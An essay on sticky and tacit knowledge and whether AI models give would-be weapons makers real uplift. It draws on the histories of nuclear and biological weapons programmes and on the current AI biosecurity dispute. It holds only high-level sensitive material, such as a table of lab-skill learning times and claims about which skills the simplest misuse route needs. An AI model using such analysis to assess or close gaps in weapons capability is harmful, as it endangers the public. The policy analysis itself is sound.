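# Sticky and Tacit Knowledge in Debates over AI Help with Weapons

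## Why some knowledge is costly to move

Sticky knowledge is knowledge that is costly to move from those who have it to those who want it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Management scholars and sociologists of science developed both ideas decades before today's AI chatbots, mostly by studying engineers and physicists. The same ideas now appear in arguments about whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. AI systems can already state much of what experts know, and the question is whether that gives a newcomer the experts' abilities.

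Researchers who try to measure this use the term "uplift" for the improvement in what a person can do with AI, compared with a stated baseline such as internet access alone. Someone who could have found the same page with a search engine gains very little from a chatbot that repeats it, even if the chatbot's answer looks alarming. The expected uplift also depends on what makes the task difficult. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay on AI and biology, suggests that AI makes a significant difference if the hard part is finding information, but contributes less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice. Older research on firms and laboratories found several other possible sources of difficulty.

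### Sticky information

Economists long treated information as nearly free to copy. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a single buyer of information could destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing it at little or no cost. In *“Sticky Information” and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), the MIT management scholar Eric von Hippel disputed this for technical work. He defined the stickiness of a unit of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a specified place in a form that a given seeker can use.

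Because the definition refers to "a given seeker", stickiness is a property of a particular transfer. The same document can be cheap to pass to one reader and very expensive to pass to another. Stickiness also depends on the provider. It rises if the provider decides to charge for access, even though the information is the same.

Tacitness is only one cause of stickiness. Another is the amount of information needed. The designers of a new aeroplane cannot know in advance which facts about its future use will matter, so to foresee every failure they would have to collect an enormous number of facts, most of them irrelevant. A further cause is the seeker's own background. Von Hippel gives the example of an artist who wants to make pictures from fractals and receives a complete program written for mathematicians, but cannot use it. The artist lacks what Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had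 earlier called absorptive capacity, the ability, built on prior knowledge, to recognise, take in and use new knowledge.

From the definition von Hippel drew four predictions about where people will do their problem solving.

- **It stays where the information is.** The users of one jet engine, working with it day to day, learned over a decade to maintain it for 30 percent of the original cost.
- **It shuttles between sites when each holds something the other needs.** A Danish bakery developing a frozen cake for a British retail chain sent over five successive versions in three months. The British tasted, the Danes adjusted the recipe, and neither had to learn the other's trade.
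- **People divide it up when shuttling costs too much.** They look for subproblems that each draw on one body of sticky information. Giving one firm an aircraft's body and another its engine works much better than giving them the front half and the back half.
- **Somebody pays to make the information easier to move.** A chip manufacturer can put what it knows about its own factory into a design program, and customers can then design their own chips.

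The incentive to make that last kind of investment grows with the number of people who will want the same information. This is one reason to ask how AI affects transfer costs.

As evidence that the costs are real, von Hippel cited David Teece's *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), which added up the resources that companies used in 26 projects to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. Transfer costs averaged 19 percent of total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent, in projects where both sides wanted the transfer to succeed. These figures cover the cost of conveying and absorbing the know-how needed to organise the work, run it and check its quality, but not the knowledge embodied in equipment, blueprints and specifications. The range matters as much as the mean, because at the low end moving this know-how added little to a project's cost.

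Von Hippel's other main example was a set of 27 equipment failures, which Tyre and von Hippel (1997) later described in full in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*. The failures concerned two new machines for assembling circuit boards, in two factories of one electronics company. The engineers responsible for the machines worked in separate laboratories, and each move between laboratory and plant took two to three hours of driving. They made 61 such moves, more than two per problem. In 87 percent of the visits, the engineers went to look at something or run tests on it. Only 13 percent involved much joint inquiry with colleagues. The engineers could understand the nature of a problem without seeing it for themselves in only 2 of the 27 cases.

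One of those problems shows why. Operators kept reporting that a machine was drifting out of tolerance. The engineer, working by telephone, concluded that they were programming it wrongly, which they kept denying. When the engineer finally visited, he or she immediately saw two loose screws on the camera head. The missing information was not tacit. The operators could have checked the screws in a minute if asked, but the engineer did not know to ask. Any remote adviser can fail in this way, however knowledgeable. The sample is small and comes from one firm, and the data rest largely on recollection backed by logbooks, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The way the telephone diagnosis failed is less likely to be peculiar to circuit boards.

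### Barriers between willing partners

Good practices often fail to spread even within a single company, where patents are not a barrier. Szulanski (1996) studied why in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*. Internal stickiness is his term for the difficulty of moving a working practice from one part of an organisation to another. He distrusted cost as a measure of stickiness because nobody knows what the same transfer would have cost without the difficulty. Instead, he asked participants about problems at each stage of the transfer, and about delays, overspending and unmet expectations.

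Managers already blamed motivation for the difficulty of moving knowledge between units, believing that some units hoard what they know and others resent anything "not invented here". Szulanski tested that explanation against knowledge-related barriers. More than 60 companies expressed interest in taking part, and the eight that reached the final stage returned 271 questionnaires on 122 transfers of 38 practices. The responses came from the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it and a third party. He then used canonical correlation to find the weighted mix of nine possible barriers and the weighted mix of five measures of difficulty that tracked each other most closely.

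The recipient's weak absorptive capacity had the largest weight, about 0.53. Causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about which features of a practice make it work, was next at 0.34. It can be so deep that people cannot explain even afterwards why a copy succeeded or failed. An arduous (distant and laborious) relationship between source and recipient had almost the same weight, 0.33. The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18, and the source's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.05.

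Missing answers cut the main analysis behind this ranking to 87 of the 271 questionnaires, though the same three barriers ranked highest in a second analysis of 142. The study is correlational, and, as Szulanski acknowledged, its sample mostly missed transfers that companies had abandoned. The finding on motivation seems less reliable than the rest. Szulanski selected companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were already trying to, so motivation may have varied too little among them to show how much it matters. His later work, which looked at each stage separately, gave motivation a larger role. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he found motivation and the source's perceived reliability to be significant barriers in three of the four stages. He also found that an eager recipient could make the first period of use harder.

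A survey of cooperating firms supports only a modest claim about a group trying to build a weapon in secret. Knowledge can fail to move even when the holder is willing, both parties have the same employer and nobody is hiding. A covert group would probably have more difficulty, since it may have no source to visit and any source it does have will be hard to reach, but the data don't measure how much more. Some differences also help the group, since a firm wants a practice that works every day for years, whereas a terrorist cell may need something to work once. Szulanski told the companies to leave out any practice that one person could perform alone, so his results have no bearing on a lone actor attempting a one-person task.

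Covert groups would also have to improvise, and a later study suggests that this could make knowledge harder to transfer. Jensen and Szulanski (2004), in *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices in Cross-Border Knowledge Transfers*, analysed 122 internal transfers and found that adaptation made cross-border transfer significantly stickier. They had expected the reverse, and scholars of multinational firms had generally advised some tailoring of a practice to local conditions. The result may partly reflect how they measured adaptation. Their questionnaire included items on whether the recipient had made "unnecessary" modifications or gone against an expert's advice, so a high adaptation score is partly a count of mistakes. Trouble during a transfer might also drive people to adapt, rather than the other way round.

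An eight-year study at Rank Xerox, the European arm of the copier company, gives some independent support to the advice to copy first and change later. Szulanski and Jensen (2004) found evidence that a template, a working example for the recipient to copy, helps to overcome stickiness. But close contact with the source does not always help. *Overcoming Stickiness*, a 2016 analysis of 116 transfers, reported that making room for tacit exchange early reduced difficulty when causal ambiguity was high, but increased it when the relationship between source and recipient was arduous.

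### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He argued in 1958 that skilled people follow rules that they do not know as rules. For example, swimmers stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs, but most could not explain this. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge in words, symbols or diagrams, which people can store and copy. Polanyi reasoned that if nobody can specify an art in detail, a master can pass it on to an apprentice only by example.

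The most influential field study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins described how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. Collins had already written up the study when a referee told him that its subject was tacit knowledge. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and of five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that built a working laser had learned how through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had one. People twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

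The papers did not suffice, partly because researchers wrote the early ones to claim priority and competitors held things back. One scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". In more interesting cases, the source was candid but did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a component, along with the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found the machining impossible. A third filed the part roughly by hand, an American laboratory used lengths of banister rail, and both lasers worked. This is another example of causal ambiguity, which here made the task look harder than it was.

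Collins did not claim that no laboratory could ever work from print. He had picked a new and experimental field, where unwritten know-how was likely to be unusually plentiful and easy to see. He also recorded that anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser before could build another in a few days, a fact that later users of the study tend to leave out.

Harry Collins later came to think that he had treated several different things as one. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Other writers divide it differently, and the labels do not correspond.

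Collins's relational tacit knowledge is close to what writers on weapons call weak tacit knowledge, which is know-how that somebody could write down but usually does not, or that is hard to find. People may be keeping it secret, or may not realize that the other person needs telling. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins said that a lot of what the laser builders had lacked was of this kind, and that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. This is a large concession, because the laser is the best-known case in the field. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the Dynamics of Uncomfortable Knowledge*, accept that some weak tacit knowledge can become explicit, but they object when policy papers treat all tacit knowledge that way and leave out the skills that people get only from trial and error or from a master.

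Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill that people acquire by practice, such as hand technique or balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe it, but a description of how cyclists balance would not enable a beginner to do it.

Communal tacit knowledge is know-how that a working group holds but no single member fully has. The weapons analyst Jonathan Tucker (2011) used the term in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* for teams of specialists whose separate skills fit together. He contrasted it with "personal" tacit knowledge, which one individual can hold and which includes bodily skill, among much else. Tucker's "communal" knowledge differs from Collins's similar-sounding "collective" knowledge, which a person picks up only by living in a society, such as a master baker's sense of which loaves are good enough to sell. A baker working alone still has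 that sense, but a team's communal knowledge may be lost if the team breaks up.

Revill and Jefferson, who write on biological weapons, call the concept of tacit knowledge "disparately conceptualised". Under Collins's scheme, a secret counts as tacit because an outsider cannot learn it without an insider's help. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, examines this supposedly minor category because it shows how unclear the line is between tacit and explicit knowledge. A classified drawing is explicit to the engineer who has it and tacit, in this sense, to everyone outside. A leak would quickly make the drawing explicit to outsiders too, but no leak could pass on a surgeon's manual skill. Readers of the weapons histories, including those by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on nuclear arms and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on biological ones, therefore need to check each time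 which kind of tacit knowledge the historian means.

Stickiness and tacitness therefore don't always occur together. Knowledge can be fully written down and still be sticky, because there is too much of it, because the holder charges for it, or because the reader lacks the training to use it, like the artist with the mathematicians' program. Tacit knowledge, meanwhile, can be quick to learn. As Tucker pointed out, the time a person needs depends on how complex the task is and how much skill it takes, and for some tasks an hour beside someone who knows the trick may be enough. If knowledge is tacit, a text will probably leave some of it out, but the task determines how long a newcomer would need to learn the missing part and whether anything short of in-person teaching could help.

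## What the histories of weapons programmes show

Several countries have been slow to build a weapon that another country had already built, even with some of that country's information. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) gives the best-known explanation. It argues that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and that the world could therefore partly lose the ability to make the bomb if designers stopped work and trained no successors. Its broad definition of tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes, covers both know-how that people could write down and skill that they could not.

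They drew on the wartime record, interviews with weapons designers and the later spread of the bomb, and thought this evidence supported their argument strongly but not conclusively.

### What Los Alamos underestimated

Physicists already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb by April 1943, when Robert Serber lectured to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American wartime bomb laboratory. Some thought the only real difficulty was producing the nuclear material, which was not the laboratory's job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

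The laboratory grew partly because it took on plutonium purification, but MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on practical tasks that had looked simple. The physicists had expected to buy one major part from the armed forces but ended up designing it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists because they needed people who could handle very small samples. When their work on one problem became too mathematical, much of the physical intuition reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on fluid motion.

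Some of the surprises had little to do with tacit knowledge. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors differed from earlier samples in a way that ruled out one planned design. Once someone had measured this difference, anyone could write it down. The wartime record is good evidence that leading experts misjudged how much work it would take to turn an idea into a working device, but it is weaker evidence about how much of that work a later group would have to repeat if it had the results on paper.

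### Judgement and apprenticeship

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about the design process, avoiding classified matters. By then designers simulated nuclear explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers said that all these programs were approximations, and that a prediction within 25 percent of the measured result counted as pretty good. A designer needed experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put this experience into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

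New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. A recruit with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s. Production plants also depended on designers' judgement, sending the Livermore laboratory in California 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to ask whether a nick or scratch on some component mattered.

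MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested taking this testimony "with a pinch of salt". Some of it had been part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and the designers had reason to defend a threatened occupation. They had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons that worked close to the limits of performance, where small differences matter. Larger and more basic designs tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal than about building a first bomb.

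### Countries that had help

The history of proliferation gives a more direct test of whether tacit knowledge matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if it does, the skills should be about as hard for later programmes to create as they were for the first, and attempts to copy a weapon should tend to produce something different. They compared the programmes they could date.

| Programme | Design help from an earlier programme | Start of work to first test |
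|---|---|---|
| United States | None existed | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's diagram and detailed description | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory | 1947–1952 |
| France | None known | 1955–1960 |
| China | Papers that departing Soviet advisers had shredded but left legible | about 1955–1964 |

All the later programmes took longer than the original American one. The Soviet Union set out to copy the American bomb from documents that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to its intelligence service. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, had to explain why he wanted as many as 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. Britain had planned for fewer than 400 staff in all its atomic research, but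 by 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

We can't tell from the dates how much of this delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry after a devastating war. In Britain, other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, and there was less money for producing nuclear material. If personal know-how had been the main constraint, Britain should have finished faster than the Soviet Union, since it had veterans of Los Alamos and the Soviets had only documents, but it took a year longer. The British bomb did differ from the American one, as the theory predicts, but the first change was deliberate, made because the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon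 on board.

Livermore makes a better comparison, because it was in the same country as Los Alamos and its staff could read the older laboratory's documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards, and it had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos, which may partly explain the failures. The overseas programmes, by contrast, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that this counts against a strong version of their view, in which such knowledge can hardly be passed on at all.

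### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi used "uninvention" to mean that, after disarmament, the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost even though the physics remained in textbooks. If the designers died without teaching anyone, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of what they knew how to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a test ban could accidentally cause the same loss, as experienced designers retired and their successors had no tests to learn from.

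They qualified the thesis in three ways. Earlier programmes have given any later one useful information about how hard the task is. Some of the relevant skill also exists in civilian nuclear power and non-nuclear military work, and would survive there. Finally, they could not rule out a simpler route to a crude but workable weapon. They wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so. This last qualification limits how far the thesis applies to terrorism, since most of the evidence comes from states that wanted reliable military weapons.

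More recent work gives tacit knowledge a smaller role in disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of this knowledge as one part of undoing a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing how people talk about nuclear weapons.

In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in an American intelligence journal, Michael Aaron Dennis considered what the thesis means for a state trying to get the bomb now. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to act. Dennis relied partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi for the British, Soviet and Livermore cases, so his article is not independent support for their history. He added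 material on how states get round the problem. India and Israel seem to have drawn on their civilian nuclear programmes, and Dennis took reports that Iran had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as a sign that it was trying to buy the skill.

He also pointed out that what counts as tacit changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, so a user now needs only to learn to run the machine. The argument for uninvention rests on the assumption that people would have to relearn lost skills, but equipment may by then replace some of those skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi had considered bought equipment and thought that Iraq's nuclear programme was evidence against relying on it. Iraq was very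 successful at buying key items, but its staff still needed time to learn to run them.

### Biological weapons programmes

The fullest account of tacit knowledge in biological weapons is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She argued that the greatest barrier to making these weapons is access to specialised knowledge. Materials and equipment are less of a barrier than they are for nuclear weapons, because most have civilian uses and are on sale. Living organisms also behave unpredictably and are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, so working with them takes more experience.

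With a colleague, she recorded oral histories from former members of the American and Soviet programmes, including technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists. She also used archives and did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan. The book compares those two large programmes with three smaller, covert ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which also includes her reply.

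Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees described long periods of learning, even among very able people. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that the founders of Vector, a Soviet virus research centre, recruited excellent virologists from a nearby university who had never worked on weapons. The recruits spent about five years learning to do so, with training from weapons scientists at another site. Veterans of the American programme told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

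She attributed the outcomes to how each programme organised its work, how its managers behaved and whether its specialists could work together. Outside conditions also mattered, such as foreign help, the programme's ability to absorb new knowledge, money and political support. The American programme had excellent scientists but suffered from repeated reorganisation and low priority. After almost three decades it had a full capacity for research, production and testing, but no weapon that suited the military. The Soviet programme had far more money and people, but rigid planning, shortages and political interference encouraged some staff to fake results.

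She attributes much of the programmes' difficulty to secrecy. A covert programme divides its staff into compartments, so someone working on a problem may not know that a colleague down the corridor has solved it. Its leaders also tend to put trust ahead of competence when they appoint people. South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one facility, and Iraq's replaced capable scientists with loyalists.

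#### The transfer to Stepnogorsk

Her most instructive case is the Soviet attempt to produce an anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant belonged to Biopreparat, which *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* describes as formally part of a civilian administration but funded by the defence ministry. A Russian institute had designed the weapon and sent Stepnogorsk extensive protocols and samples, but the staff still could not produce it. She recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which applies her argument to AI, that a team from the institute had to come and work beside them before they could fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant, its staff and local conditions took three more years of experiment. Production took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

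This case is close to the experiments that sociologists would like to run but can't. The same state controlled both sites, the source wanted the transfer to succeed, and the recipients were trained people with proper facilities. Stepnogorsk eventually succeeded, but the documents were clearly not enough for these recipients to do this job in the time they had. The reason is less clear. Most of the five years seem to have been spent on adaptation, which would have been necessary even if the original team had written down everything it knew about its own site. A smaller task than production at a large plant might have needed less adaptation.

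#### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and failed with both. It had more money and a more stable base than most terrorist groups, enough that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it operated more like a state. But it had nobody with suitable expertise. According to Hear This Idea, the head of the biological programme knew some biology, but not the kind that applied to these agents, and the others knew none. The group also lost some of what it had learned when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for fear of discovery.

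Aum's failure with biological weapons shows that money and determination are not sufficient. It doesn't show that a lack of tacit knowledge was the cause, because the people involved also lacked textbook knowledge. A group that understood the biology but had little laboratory practice would be a better test. Secrecy and poor leadership can't fully explain the failure, because the same covert and autocratic cult managed to release a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

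### Other explanations for the outcomes

Both works rely on what people remembered, and sometimes on what they said when an interviewer pressed them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he replied that of course it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work from beginning to end. At each stage he noticed something else the terrorists would have to know, and he concluded that it was not so simple. American veterans responded the same way. Experts may well forget how much they know until somebody makes them spell it out, as the idea of tacit knowledge would predict. But the story could also be explained by a sympathetic witness coming round to a persistent interviewer's view.

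The small number of cases is a more serious problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains five programmes by about eight factors, which she says interact. Alexander Montgomery, a reviewer for Eden and colleagues, wanted a table comparing the programmes on each factor, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it might oversimplify. Without such a comparison, a reader can't separate the effect of missing skill from that of bad management. Montgomery also noted that the Soviet programme had so many troubles that its failure to make weapons from genetically engineered organisms is weak evidence about whether better-managed scientists could do it.

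Another reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, asked how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything if it had the wrong structure for using knowledge. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped, by giving Soviet scientists places to hide from Moscow that their Iraqi counterparts did not have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that political officers sat in every Soviet facility, and that some directors had managed to work around the system. She added that South Africa's scientists had complete freedom, and that the head of their programme used it for personal gain. Her general reply is that management and secrecy do their harm by stopping people from creating and sharing knowledge, so they fit within her explanation. That is plausible, but some of the knowledge that secrecy rules keep from people is ordinary information, which could be shared in a document if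 the rules allowed it. Her evidence doesn't show how much of the harm would remain if that information were shared.

The lessons of these histories also depend on what counts as success. Hymans complained that the book never defined it properly and seemed to use a battlefield standard. An army needs a weapon that it can aim, that acts predictably and that spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people does not. He gave the example of an accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet plant in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. He added that South Africa's programme had done its main job of supplying assassins.

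In her reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, she said, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, even though their armed forces were disappointed, and the other three failed. She regarded the 1979 leak as an accident with an agent still under development, not as evidence of a finished weapon. Montgomery wondered whether governments might simply let hostile groups waste their effort. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that biological weapons are feasible, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

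The same definition explains why she left out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who carried out a crude salmonella attack in Oregon in 1984. They wanted only local contamination, so they did not have a biological weapon in her sense. Her finding that such weapons are hard to make therefore doesn't apply to attacks on that scale.

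## The dispute over whether AI can pass on know-how

The documents sent to the staff at Stepnogorsk contained only what the designers had thought to write down. An AI model can answer follow-up questions, and some models can analyse a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Scholars of past weapons programmes and AI risk researchers disagree about whether such help could replace the designers' visit.

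### The case against "de-skilling"

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the idea that AI lets unskilled people do what used to take experts. She points out that people have said the same of new biological technologies, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, since the 1980s. She argues that they overrated access to technology each time, and that programmes were held back by the difficulty of building up skills, fitting the parts of the work together and adapting methods to local conditions.

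She argues that AI doesn't change this, because whatever a model writes is explicit knowledge. A protocol (the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure) contains only what its writers managed to put into words, and they wrote it for their own laboratory. Someone elsewhere has different water, equipment and colleagues, and must adapt it. On Hear This Idea, she gave an example from civilian research, in which a Belgian postdoctoral researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory mastering one difficult technique but could not make it work after returning home, perhaps because of the water. This is good evidence that local conditions matter, but weaker evidence about the limits of text, because the researcher had learned from experts in person and still failed.

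She also argues that novices cannot judge what a model tells them. They may miss a critical error in its instructions, and when an experiment fails they can't tell whether they or the instructions were at fault. Experts can judge better, but they still have to test the advice in the laboratory. How much this matters depends on how often models are wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025 often gave novices incorrect advice, but that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. Better models won't entirely solve the problem, because a model has only the user's account of the laboratory to go on, and a novice may not know what to report, much as the factory operators never thought to mention two loose screws.

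Her broadest argument is that tacit knowledge resides in several "reservoirs": individuals, teams, an organisation's culture and the way it structures its work. No one person can hold all of this knowledge, and she maintains that people need all of it to replicate past work or adapt it to a new purpose. She therefore objects when analysts reduce tacit knowledge to laboratory tips that a better tool could record.

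One possible reply is that AI could let a smaller team do the work, so less know-how has to be shared. The interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested something similar about automation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's general answer, as George Mason University (2024) summarised it, was that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. More recent work gives some reason to doubt that the user will always have to supply that expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, models that can operate other software. The agents managed the first steps of using specialised biological programs, which could lower the expertise needed to use them. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that the agents could produce a working design, and recommended testing that separately.

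### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the existing research and found no immediate risk from the AI models of the time, but called that research immature and often speculative. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that such reassurance could be dangerous. They say that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on the idea that weapons development needs tacit knowledge.

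Brent and McKelvey's main counterexample is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who made explosives and built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, Breivik had no real scientific training and relied heavily on the internet, yet he got from an initial idea to a working device. His notes describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly dealing with unexpected problems, which is the kind of judgement that supposedly takes an apprenticeship. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques researchers use with animal viruses. They also cite past efforts to document how researchers make viruses as evidence that text can convey how to do such work.

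Breivik's case shows that a person can learn dangerous technical work alone from text, but not how many people could, because it leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. His case also comes from chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that living organisms are much less predictable. Aum Shinrikyo's record fits her view better, since the cult succeeded only with a chemical weapon. Breivik succeeded without AI, so the concern about AI must mainly be about people who would have failed with the internet alone.

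Brent and McKelvey used these cases to identify "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about one test case, producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user. But they tested the quality of the guidance, and only a laboratory trial with people can show whether a newcomer could act on it.

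The two sides also define "tacit" differently, and each definition settles part of the question in advance. For Brent and McKelvey, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, so a model can make it explicit by describing a technique, but the user may still be unable to do the task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that words always leave something out, and that people pick up the rest by working side by side. A chatbot can therefore never supply tacit knowledge in her sense, though a user might still acquire it by practising with a chatbot's help.

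Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist at the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that AI results on a virology troubleshooting test had disproved the claim that nothing could ever overcome the tacit knowledge barrier. He acknowledged that the test does not cover hand skills. His evidence therefore mostly concerns weak tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but usually don't, and leaves open whether AI can pass on the somatic kind.

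### Which skills a harmful outcome requires

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak say they think how long a skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it matter more than why the skill is hard to put into words. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to place skills on a spectrum.

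| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to equipment, scale, organism or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object that people treat all of these skills as one barrier, which makes it look higher than it is. They say the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

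These figures show that many people have basic skills, but a person working alone might still find them hard to learn. Students usually have teachers and an equipped laboratory. Abi Olvera, who wrote the essay on tacit knowledge for Second Thoughts, reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts even to transfer small amounts of liquid correctly. A reader who had worked with DNA replied in the comments that this was a slight exaggeration and that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for the vast majority of such work. Researchers could settle this part of the dispute by timing how long novices take to learn these skills.

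SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree less about the harder skills than they seem to. The SecureBio essay allows months to years for adjusting a procedure to local conditions, which took the Soviet team at Stepnogorsk three years. They differ over whether a harmful outcome requires that much adjustment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that anyone who takes a protocol to a new place has to adapt it, whereas Jia and colleagues think that some of the hardest skills to acquire are unnecessary. Neither side can fully prove its case in public, because describing the easiest route would help someone follow it.

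### One stage or the whole programme

Brent and McKelvey's test covered one part of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such tests that a biological agent must go through further stages to become a weapon, and that each stage needs different skills. She adds that the American and Soviet programmes both had agents that failed partway through. A model's success at one stage doesn't refute this argument, but it may still change the overall risk.

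Suppose a project has five independent stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The whole project has about a 3 percent chance of success. If AI raises one stage to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to just under 6 percent. If AI instead raises every stage to 70 percent, the overall chance is about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, and real stages affect one another, but the example shows how modest help throughout a project could matter more than excellent help with one stage.

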